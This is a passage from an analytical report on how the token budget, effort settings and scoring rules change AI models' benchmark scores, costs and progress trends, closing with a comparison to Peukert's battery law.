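| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples | 75.7% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% |

At high effort, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because too many answers were missing. The unanswered tasks tended to be harder, so 82% is probably too high an estimate for the full set. If the missing answers count as wrong, the score is about 30%.

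The o3 released in April fell short of the preview's December scores, and its smaller budget was only one reason. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 had less computation available than the preview and was a different model, tuned for chat and products. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks.

The preview's two scores suggest that budget alone doesn't explain the drop. Using 170 times as many tokens added 11.8 points, or 5.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, falling from 75.7% to 53% would take a 20,000-fold cut, from 335,000 tokens per task to about 17. Scores can change faster at small budgets, so the real cut could be much smaller, but these results can't separate the effect of the budget from that of the other changes between the preview and the released model.

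#### The benchmark series in late 2026

The puzzles that o3 attempted no longer separate the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores for three models from November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions, and its score also depends on how few moves the model needs. Test conditions can greatly change the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds. The standard one keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Costs are for the whole run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

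| Effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Going from max to low effort lowers the score by 45 points in the standard scaffold and by less than 1 point with the adapter. Lower effort didn't save money, probably because a model at higher effort works out a game sooner and needs fewer turns.

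The adapter gives the higher scores, but it may be at least as realistic a test, since developers can use both of its features through OpenAI's own interface. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an earlier dispute over the test set-up, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official scaffold, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up makes comparisons between companies fair.

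Both arguments are reasonable, but a single comparison shouldn't mix the two scaffolds. OpenAI's release table for GPT-6 Astra mixes them by listing Astra's 99.9% from the adapter next to Sol's 7.8% from the standard scaffold. Astra's best score in the standard scaffold was 62.7%.

### Headline settings and default settings

A note below the results on OpenAI's September 2026 release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reads "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." The scores in the table may therefore come from different effort settings, and a customer who picks one setting may not match all of them. For example, the reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 comes from high effort, and the model scored 1.3 points lower at max effort.

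Choosing the highest score also favours lucky runs. Suppose a model performs equally well at six settings, and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If it were run once at each setting, the highest score would be about 1.9 points too high on average.

The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, gives each model's score at its highest available effort unless otherwise noted. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, it lists 49.1% for Fable 5.2 at extra high effort and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. The other Gemini scores have no effort label, so under Anthropic's rule they come from the highest setting.

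Models in these tables seem to get less of an advantage from extra attempts. OpenAI prints a single-attempt score for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, although it also has a higher score for four attempts. Agentpedia reports that Anthropic averaged five trials of the earlier Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. Averaging makes a score more precise without raising it the way taking the best of five would.

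Developers who don't choose an effort setting often get less than the maximum effort. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) reports that in July 2026 the three GPT-5.6 models defaulted to medium effort, while Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 defaulted to high. Claude Opus 5 also defaults to high, the third of its five levels, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* quotes advice to use high as the default for Fable 5 and save extra high for the hardest problems.

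How much the default lowers the score depends on the model and the task. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the same 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at high and max effort. On ARC-AGI-2 the scores are 88.3% and 90.4%, a difference of two or three tasks if the test set still has the 120 tasks it had in 2025. ARC Prize found a much larger gap for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. In the standard scaffold, the model scored 24 points lower at medium effort, the default for the GPT-5.6 models, than at max.

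Developers sometimes also publish lower-effort results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 led an earlier version of FrontierCode even at medium effort.

Other test conditions can be unavailable to users at any effort setting. OpenAI turned off its production safeguards to test GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model scored 100%, but at launch the public version refused to write even a demonstration attack. OpenAI also warns that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly from that of the versions it tested, because the instructions and tools differ.

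### Credit for the best of several answers

GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 55.9% and 68.7%. The four-attempt scores are useful to someone who can try four times and recognise a working answer, while the one-attempt scores are more relevant to someone who tries once.

If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would solve about 96% of tasks within four attempts. It actually solved 68.7%, so it failed many of the same tasks on all four attempts. A reader who sees only a four-attempt score can't tell whether the model solves most tasks reliably or solves many of them only occasionally.

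Scores can also include several answers within one attempt. As described earlier, McFadyen and colleagues let models keep submitting answers and gave credit if any of them was right. Their reported gains allow a rough estimate of how often the first answer was right in the runs without feedback:

| Benchmark | First answer right | Any answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24% | 33% |
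| HealthBench | 36% | 49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 53% | 66% |
| TerminalBench | 56% | 64% |

On HealthBench, an answer counts as right if it scores above the median. On Humanity's Last Exam, a person who read only the first answer would get a right one about a quarter of the time, compared with a third under the more generous rule.

Success rates fell on most benchmarks when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, which they consider arguably closer to real use. They report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, but that can only be true of the last answer, because their figures show that counting the first answer instead of the best one lowers the score by 12.7 points.

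The fairest scoring rule depends on how people use the model. A programmer usually receives the code after the agent has made any corrections, so the last answer matters. On SWE-Bench Pro, giving credit for any correct answer doesn't raise the score above what the last answer earns. A person with a medical question usually reads the first reply, and asking the model to reconsider may make a good reply worse, so the any-answer score is too high for that use.

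### Listed prices and actual costs

A customer who wants to reproduce a headline score also needs to know what doing so would cost. Release pages usually give a price per token. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50. A customer can't tell from these prices which model is cheaper for a given task, because one may use many more tokens than the other.

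*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, ran eight reasoning models on 12 sets of tasks, including mathematics, science questions, programming and work by agents. It compared every pair of models on each set, and in 32% of the 336 comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash had a listed price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more across all the tasks.

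The first version of the paper covered nine task sets and found reversals in 21.8% of comparisons. It traced most of them to reasoning tokens, which customers pay for but often can't see. On one competition problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both answered correctly, with explanations of similar length. GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749, so Gemini cost about 2.5 times as much despite its lower price per token.

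To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs without reasoning tokens, and 70% of the reversals disappeared. In the revised version, which added tasks for agents, they also attribute reversals to the number of turns, since one model could take ten times as many turns as another on the same task.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5, although its listed price was lower. This is the most extreme reversal, but the comparison is partly unfair because Haiku apparently answered without extended reasoning. The cost difference between Gemini and GPT-5.2, which both reasoned at length, was about sixfold.

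Moon points out that the study used only one reasoning setting per model and analysed cost separately from quality. A model that costs more may also answer more questions correctly, so a price reversal doesn't by itself make the model with the lower listed price a bad buy. Chen and colleagues also set the models to use their full reasoning ability, so a customer using a lower setting could see the models rank in a different order.

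Even for one model, the cost of a single question is hard to predict. When Chen and colleagues repeated a question, the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. Moon gave 30 competition mathematics problems to Claude Fable 5 at its default setting. The model solved them all at an average cost of 22 cents per problem, but the median was 10 cents and the most expensive problem cost $1.99. GPT-5.6 Terra, also at its default setting, solved 28 of the 30 for about 2 cents each.

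Moon also compared asking Claude Sonnet 5 for high effort with leaving the setting blank, which also gives high effort according to Anthropic's documentation. Accuracy was 92.7% with the explicit request and 91.3% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The explicit request cost 15% more per call on average, but Moon always queued it first, so the order of the calls may have affected the cost. Still, customers can't assume that two requests with the same documented setting will cost the same.

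### When the maximum is the right score

A maximum-effort score is better for readers who want to know what a model can do at all. McFadyen and colleagues argue that results at large budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at small budgets show what people with less money could. A safety tester who wants to know whether a model could help attack a power grid should also test it above the default setting, because a determined attacker would use the larger budget.

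A success with any budget shows that the model can do the task, but a failure at low effort may only mean that the budget was too small. o3's larger run spent $4,560 per puzzle, which made no commercial sense in 2024, when a person would solve one for $5. The run was still good evidence that an AI system could solve most of these puzzles. ARC Prize advised readers at the time to plan for such abilities to become competitive with human work fairly soon. In October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly above the o3 preview's best result. Some of that progress may come from training on the benchmark's public tasks.

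This is a better reason to use maximum-effort scores in a safety report than on a product page, where many readers are deciding what to buy. It also implies that the headline tables use too small a budget for safety testing. GPT-6 Astra scores 88.0% on SRE-Bench at maximum effort with one attempt, but an attacker who can check the results could try four times and reach 99.2%.

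## Model rankings and progress trends that shift with the budget

One of KLB's two "100 Ah" batteries delivers more charge at 10 amperes, and the other delivers more at 100. Similarly, one AI model can score higher than another at a small budget but lower at a large one. Even when the same model leads at every budget, the size of its lead can change. On FrontierML, Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 20 points on a $10 budget and by 29 points on a $200 budget.

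### Four models under seven token caps

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, looked for such crossings in four open models: LLaMA-3 8B, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen-3 32B and LLaMA-3.3 70B. The number before the "B" is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. They tested the models on GSM8K (1,319 grade-school mathematics problems), MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (science questions).

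Each model answered every question seven times, with the cap on its response doubling each time, from 64 tokens to 4,096. A response that hit the cap before giving a final answer counted as wrong. The table shows the two best models at four of the caps. A lead counts as clear if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

| Benchmark | Cap (tokens) | Leader | Runner-up | Clear lead? |
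|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% | Yes |
| GSM8K | 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 76.6% | No |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Qwen-3 32B, 80.2% | Yes |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen-3 32B, 91.7% | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 21.3% | LLaMA-3 8B, 13.5% | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 512 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 49.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 30.0% | Yes |
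| MATH-500 | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 67.1% | No |
| GPQA Diamond | 256 | LLaMA-3 8B, 7.1% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 4.5% | No |
| GPQA Diamond | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 13.6% | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50.0% | No |

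On GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, different models have clear leads at different token caps. Qwen-3 32B changes most on GSM8K, rising from last place with about 8% at 256 tokens to second place with about 92% at 4,096. The evidence is weaker for MATH-500, where GPT-OSS 20B takes the lead only at the largest cap and by a margin that could be due to chance.

#### Answers that were merely cut off

Most of these reversals probably occur because some models write shorter responses than others. LLaMA-3 8B, the smallest model, led on GPQA Diamond at 512 tokens with 21.2%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. It led mainly because the other models ran out of tokens more often. Qwen-3 32B writes long reasoning before answering, and even the 4,096-token cap cut off 59.7% of its responses on this benchmark, compared with 0.5% for LLaMA-3.3 70B.

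To separate reasoning from brevity, Guedes de Souza and Panisson also compared the models on only the questions that all four finished. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B still beat Qwen-3 32B, by 95.9% to 93.2% on GSM8K and by 85.9% to 64.8% on the 71 remaining GPQA Diamond questions. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B led when every question counted, but Qwen-3 32B led on the questions that all four finished, so GPT-OSS 20B ranked first on the full set because it finished more often.

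These checks all use the largest cap, so they show which model answers best when it has room to finish, but not whether the models' ranking on finished answers changes with the cap. At small caps, the four models finish too few of the same questions for a useful comparison.

The reversals still matter to a user with a hard token limit. Someone building an app that must reply within 300 tokens should choose the model that does best at that length, even if another model would do better with more tokens.

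#### Right answers lost at a larger cap

As the cap rose, answers went from right to wrong on 3.6% to 25.8% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. The range was about 3% to 19% after the researchers excluded responses that had been cut off. On 86% to 94% of the affected questions, only one of the four models made this switch. Guedes de Souza and Panisson attribute the losses to "overthinking", in which extra reasoning leads a model away from a right answer.

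The experiment gives little support for that explanation. The cap only cuts off the text, and its size isn't included in the prompts. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so a model should always pick its most likely next token. A response that ends within 512 tokens should then be identical under a cap of 4,096. If a finished right answer becomes a finished wrong one under the higher cap, something other than the cap must have changed.

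Small numerical differences between runs are a more likely cause, since commercial services can produce them even at temperature zero. LLaMA-3 8B, which ran on three different services, had the most losses of this kind. Random variation would also explain why the models rarely lost the same questions. The distraction experiments by Gema and colleagues are better evidence that long reasoning can make a model lose a right answer.

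#### Choosing a model for each question

The models also succeeded on different questions. At 4,096 tokens, someone who always knew which model to ask would beat the best single model by 3.5 points on GSM8K and 27.8 points on GPQA Diamond. Guessing inflates the second figure, because four models have four chances to pick the right option.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson trained a program to choose a model based on the question and the cap, but it captured little of this gain. After training on the two mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 22.9% on GPQA Diamond across the seven caps, compared with 23.4% for always using GPT-OSS 20B. A version that ignored the cap averaged 24.2%, so what the program had learned about budgets in mathematics did not carry over to science.

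The largest cap in this study is less than a thousandth of the smallest cap McFadyen and colleagues used. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers left out systems such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 because a cap might not limit their hidden reasoning, so the result can't show how often today's best models change rank. One such change appears at larger budgets in a METR chart of time horizons, where o1 did better than its successors o3 and GPT-5 when all three had few tokens, although both successors reach longer horizons overall.

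### GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4

A comparison can also mislead when two models use different amounts of computation at what looks like the same setting. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says GPT-5.5 looked little better than GPT-5.4 until token use was equalised.

Suppose an older model scores 70% with an average of 100,000 tokens per task, and a newer one scores 71% with 30,000. A table of scores shows a gain of one point. If the older model scores 60% with 30,000 tokens, the gain at equal token use is 11 points. Both figures are correct. A user who switches models without changing any settings gets the one-point gain, while a researcher who wants to know how much better the newer model uses the same number of tokens needs the 11-point figure.

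Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026), argues that single-number benchmarks hide trends in both capability and safety. OpenAI benefits when its new models look like larger improvements, but the argument applies to any two models that use different numbers of tokens.

### What newer models do with a large budget

McFadyen and colleagues gave successive generations of models the same scaffold, prompts and token caps. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets. They also began to succeed at smaller budgets than older models did. Their scores then rose faster as the budget grew, on every benchmark except HealthBench.

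A higher score could mean that a model solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens to solve them. To separate these effects, the researchers counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate attempts. For those tasks, they measured how often attempts succeeded and how many output tokens the successful attempts used. The table shows where newer models were better by more than chance would explain.

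| Benchmark | More tasks within reach | More reliable on those tasks | Fewer tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TerminalBench | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FrontierMath | Yes | Yes | No clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | Yes | No clear change |
| HealthBench | Yes | No clear change | Yes |

Reach improved most on FrontierMath and the hacking tasks and least on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking tasks, both reach and reliability improved most on the harder problems. A small cap is most likely to cut short attempts at these problems, so a test with a small cap can miss much of the progress between generations.

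The token comparison could be unfair to newer models, because they solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues looked only at tasks that every model could solve, they found much the same pattern.

On all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less than older ones from splitting the budget into ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A test that allows many short attempts can therefore make an older model look closer to a newer one than a test with one long attempt would. These trends are rough because they come from only six models, and a model that solves most tasks on its first attempt has little to gain from the other nine.

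Curves can also flatten for different reasons in older and newer models. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview both stopped improving before the 100-million-token cap. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the 32 stages.

To track progress, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide range. Using a single matched budget would be fair in one sense, but the measured improvement would depend on the budget the tester chose.

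### A steeper trend in hacking tasks

On AISI's hacking tasks, a larger token budget gives the best models a much longer time horizon and makes that horizon grow faster from one generation to the next. The growth trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Researchers usually plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. Making that line 60% steeper shortens the doubling time from eight months to five. Over two years, the horizon would then grow about 28-fold instead of eightfold. Two forecasters who tested the same models at different budgets could therefore reach very different conclusions.

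The smaller cap probably flattens the trend because it affects newer models more. Stopping ten-hour tasks early lowers the score of a newer model that could have finished some of them, but not the score of an older model that would have failed them all anyway.

Both of AISI's trends rise even though each holds the token budget fixed, so newer models must do more with the same number of tokens. Extra tokens can't explain all of the progress.

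### Are longer horizons bought with higher spending?

METR doesn't set a common budget of this kind for its headline time horizons. It wants to know the best each model can do, so it checks that the agent had enough tokens and doesn't try to minimise the cost. In December 2025, Toby Ord asked how much of the growth in these horizons came from rising spending.

If agents handle tasks three times as long each year and their costs also triple, they stay equally competitive with human workers. If costs grow faster than task length, each new record is less affordable than the last, and real use would fall further behind the trend until prices came down.

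#### Ord's estimate

Ord used a METR chart that shows the 50% time horizon each model reaches with different amounts of money per task. Dividing the money by the horizon gives a cost per hour of human work. For example, a model that needs $20 per task to reach a two-hour horizon costs $10 an hour.

Each model has a budget at which this hourly cost is lowest. Beyond it, extra money lengthens the horizon by less and less. Grok 4 cost about $0.40 an hour at its cheapest and $13 near its plateau. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs.

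Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. The chart covered only a few models, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of the older, expensive o1. Ord therefore warned against relying on the finding that some models cost as much as people.

#### Larger tasks or more spending per task

The cost of running AI can rise without AI becoming less competitive with human labor. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt separates two reasons for rising costs. Models may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may cost more relative to the human cost of the same task.

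Suppose an agent costs $3 to run on a task that would take a person one hour, at $100 an hour, and its successor costs $24 to run on a task that would take the person eight hours. The cost has grown eightfold, but each agent costs 3% as much as the person. Progress of this kind can continue without making AI less competitive. If the successor instead cost $24 on the one-hour task, it would cost 24% as much as the person, leaving much less room for another increase.

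Greenblatt expects a model's horizon to grow roughly in proportion to its budget at first and then level off. On tasks with easily checked answers, the levelling may be gradual, with eight times the computation still doubling the horizon. A better model's horizon stays proportional up to a larger budget. On this view, most progress in 2025 came from extending that proportional range, with some exceptions, such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The graphs in the post use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but aren't evidence for it.

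#### What METR's data show

A later analysis inspired by Greenblatt's ideas tests the distinction with METR's published runs. It divides the cost of an agent's successful attempts by the human cost of the same tasks. For tasks close to each model's 50% time horizon, recent leading models cost about 3% as much as people, and this ratio has not risen across model generations.

The analysis also finds that Ord's method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model, compared with the median cost of successful attempts. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 per task for GPT-5 to reach a time horizon in that range. The curve that determines the horizon also depends on successes at much longer tasks, so the budget has to be large enough for those too. In effect, the method divides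 the cost of a four-hour task by a horizon of about an hour and a half.

A third calculation, which bears most directly on the trend, counts a success only if the agent spent less than a set share of the human cost. The 50% time horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no limit and with limits of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second. If a person costs $120 an hour, the strictest limit allows $3.75 for each hour of human work. If rising relative costs had driven the trend, it should have slowed markedly under that limit.

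This evidence has weaknesses. Agents may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for them, which would make the 3% figure too low for typical work. Including failed attempts raised the costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3 but had little effect on most other models' costs. The analysis also estimates costs from total token counts and average prices, and the models ran in different scaffolds.

These problems could hide a rising trend only if they grew worse with each generation. The 3% figure also leaves a wide margin, since three attempts would cost 9% of the human price, plus the cost of checking the results. For METR's mostly software tasks, the evidence therefore favours Greenblatt's view over Ord's.

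The distinction also affects how to read AISI's two trends. A fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens is generous for a ten-minute task but tight for a twenty-hour one, because it becomes smaller relative to the human cost as tasks get longer. The flatter trend therefore understates how fast agents would improve if their budgets stayed at a constant share of that cost.

### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's time-horizon chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, which gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

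Continued fast growth fits the view that relative costs have not been rising much. If agents had been approaching the cost of human workers in 2025, another year of such growth would have become very expensive. But the trend alone can't settle the dispute, because testers may have accepted higher costs. Repeating the cost comparison for the newer models would be a better test. METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the level of spending above which people become cheaper than AI, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

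Errors in the human completion times behind METR's trend matter less for this question. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every recalculation, although counting the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

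A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same error would put the 3% cost share between about 1.3% and 7%, still far below the human cost. The 60% difference between AISI's two budgets is large compared with these effects on the doubling time, though it comes from hacking tasks and a twentyfold range of tokens.

Most of the evidence on cost and progress also comes from tasks with automatic checks. The November update added tasks that require more judgement, and models did worse on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A larger budget may help less with such work, because attempts are harder to check.

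## How far Peukert's law fits AI models

The comparison between Peukert's law and AI inference budgets appears to be new. It is absent from battery research on the law and from the inference-budget studies described so far, so there is no earlier work to support or correct the counterparts proposed below.

### What corresponds to what

| Battery | AI model | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge time | Token budget | Good |
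| Delivered charge | Time horizon | Fair |
| Current | Hours of human work per million tokens | Follows from the two rows above |
| Rated capacity | Published score or horizon | Good |
| Cut-off voltage | Stopping rule | Loose |
| Charge recovered after a rest | Success when a stopped attempt continues | Loose |

Time horizon is a better counterpart to charge than a percentage score is, because Peukert's formula puts no upper limit on charge and a score can't pass 100%.

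Current is charge divided by time, so its counterpart for AI models is human work divided by tokens. On AISI's hacking tasks, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. That is 0.8 hours of human work per million tokens at the small budget and 0.28 at the large one. A user who wants more work from each token is limited to shorter tasks, much as a user who draws more current from a battery gets less charge.

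It is harder to find an AI equivalent for the cut-off voltage. Voltage falls as a battery drains, so the cut-off depends on the battery's condition, whereas a token cap ends an attempt however well it is going. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt after three equivalent answers in a row, which is closer to a voltage cut-off because it depends on what the agent does. Either kind of rule can affect the result, and the same researchers warn that turn caps and timeouts can make a curve look flat while extra computation still helps.

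The success rate used to define a time horizon also works like a battery's cut-off voltage. Requiring 50% success instead of 80% gives a longer horizon, just as discharging a battery to 9.6 volts instead of 10.5 gives more ampere-hours.

Battery recovery has two possible counterparts in AI agents. An agent that hits its token cap may finish the task if the tester lets it continue, much as a battery delivers more charge when the user reduces the current. Waiting doesn't help an agent, because nothing happens inside a model between calls, so the closest counterpart to resting a battery is clearing the agent's working memory.

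*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) tested this with teams of agents that share their findings and periodically discard their sessions. Each team's progress flattened before each reset. When one team kept its sessions and made 30 more proposals per agent, it gained only 1.4%. On one task, a team with resets finished 15% ahead of separate agents that kept their sessions. But it already led by 13% before its first reset, so communication may explain most of that lead. The experiment is better evidence that progress stalls in long sessions than that clearing them restores it.

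### Calculating an exponent

Peukert's law says that I^k × t is constant. Replacing the current I with charge divided by time, Q / t, gives a direct link between charge and discharge time:

Q is proportional to t^((k − 1) / k)

With k = 1.2, the power is 0.17, so a discharge that lasts 20 times as long delivers 1.65 times the charge. AISI's two budgets also differ by a factor of 20, and so do the 5-hour and 100-hour ratings of Trojan's T-105 battery, so the two pairs are easy to compare.

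| Case | Result at the smaller figure | Result at 20 times that | Growth | Power | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-105 battery | 185 Ah | 250 Ah | 1.35× | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| One recent model, hacking tasks | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 6× | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Best models, hacking tasks | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7× | 0.65 | 2.9 |

The power for the best models is ln(7) / ln(20) = 0.65, so the Peukert exponent k is 1 / (1 − 0.65), or about 2.9. Typical exponents are up to 1.5 for lead-acid batteries and about 1.3 for lithium-ion ones (Cree et al.). Time horizon therefore depends much more strongly on token budget than a battery's capacity does on discharge time.

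If the exponent of 0.65 held at larger budgets, a horizon ten times as long would need about 35 times the tokens. A battery with k = 1.2 would have to discharge for a million times as long to deliver ten times the charge, which no real battery could do.

#### What two points can show

These exponents are only illustrations. Any two points fit a power law exactly, so they can't confirm that the relationship is one. They fit a logarithmic curve just as well:

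| Budget | Power law | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 11 million | 5.3 hours | 8 hours |
| 50 million | 14 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 billion | 98 hours | 26 hours |

A measurement at about 11 million tokens would help distinguish the two curves. At a billion tokens, their predicted horizons differ by a factor of almost four.

Rounding also makes k uncertain. If "2 hours" means anything from 1.5 to 2.5 and "14 hours" anything from 13.5 to 14.5, k could be between 2.3 and 4.1. The 14-hour figure may be less certain than that range implies. METR quotes AISI as saying elsewhere that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate.

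The 2-hour figure could also be too low because AISI cut off recorded attempts instead of telling agents about the small budget. Unlike a battery, an agent can plan for the end of a test. METR advises telling agents their budget, but says it is unclear how much this matters in practice. If agents that knew about the small budget could reach 4 hours, k would fall to 1.7, close to the 1.6 of the worst flooded lead-acid batteries.

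### Human time and tokens

AISI also reports a power law between the time a skilled person needs for a task and the tokens an agent needs, based on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. For each task, AISI used the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had succeeded.

A footnote gives the exponent as roughly 0.7–1.0 and estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. It is unclear from the footnote whether tokens grow as human time to that power or human time grows as tokens to that power. The table covers both cases, starting from 10,000 tokens for a one-minute task and counting a week as 40 hours.

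| Relationship | 1 minute | 1 hour | 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's examples | Thousands | Millions | Billions |
| Tokens grow as time^0.7 | 10,000 | 180,000 | 2.3 million |
| Tokens grow as time^1.0 | 10,000 | 600,000 | 24 million |
| Time grows as tokens^0.7 | 10,000 | 3.5 million | 670 million |

Only the last row comes close to the examples, which suggests that the exponent describes human time as a function of tokens. But AISI's chart plots tokens against human time, and AISI writes in the post that the compute an agent needs scales in proportion to that time, which suggests that the exponent describes tokens as a function of human time.

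The examples are too rough to settle the question. If "thousands" can mean 420,000, an exponent of 1 gives 25 million tokens for an hour and a billion for a week, which also fits. An exponent near 1 is the only value that suits both readings. A model would then use about the same number of tokens for each hour of human work, however long the task.

The chart also can't include tasks that no agent has solved. If the missing tasks are mostly long ones that need unusually many tokens, token use rises more steeply with task length than the chart shows. AISI notes that individual tasks vary considerably around the trend.

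Neither reading gives an exponent like a battery's. If human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7, k is about 3.3, and k approaches infinity as the power approaches 1. If tokens grow as human time to the power 0.7, the length of task within reach grows faster than the token budget. No value of k above 1 can represent that, because task length would then grow as the budget to the power (k − 1) / k, which is always less than 1.

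The power of 0.65 calculated from the time horizons is lower than either reading implies, but it measures something different. AISI's chart records the fewest tokens with which any agent succeeded, whereas a time horizon requires one model to succeed 80% of the time. A model can fail a long task for reasons other than a lack of tokens.

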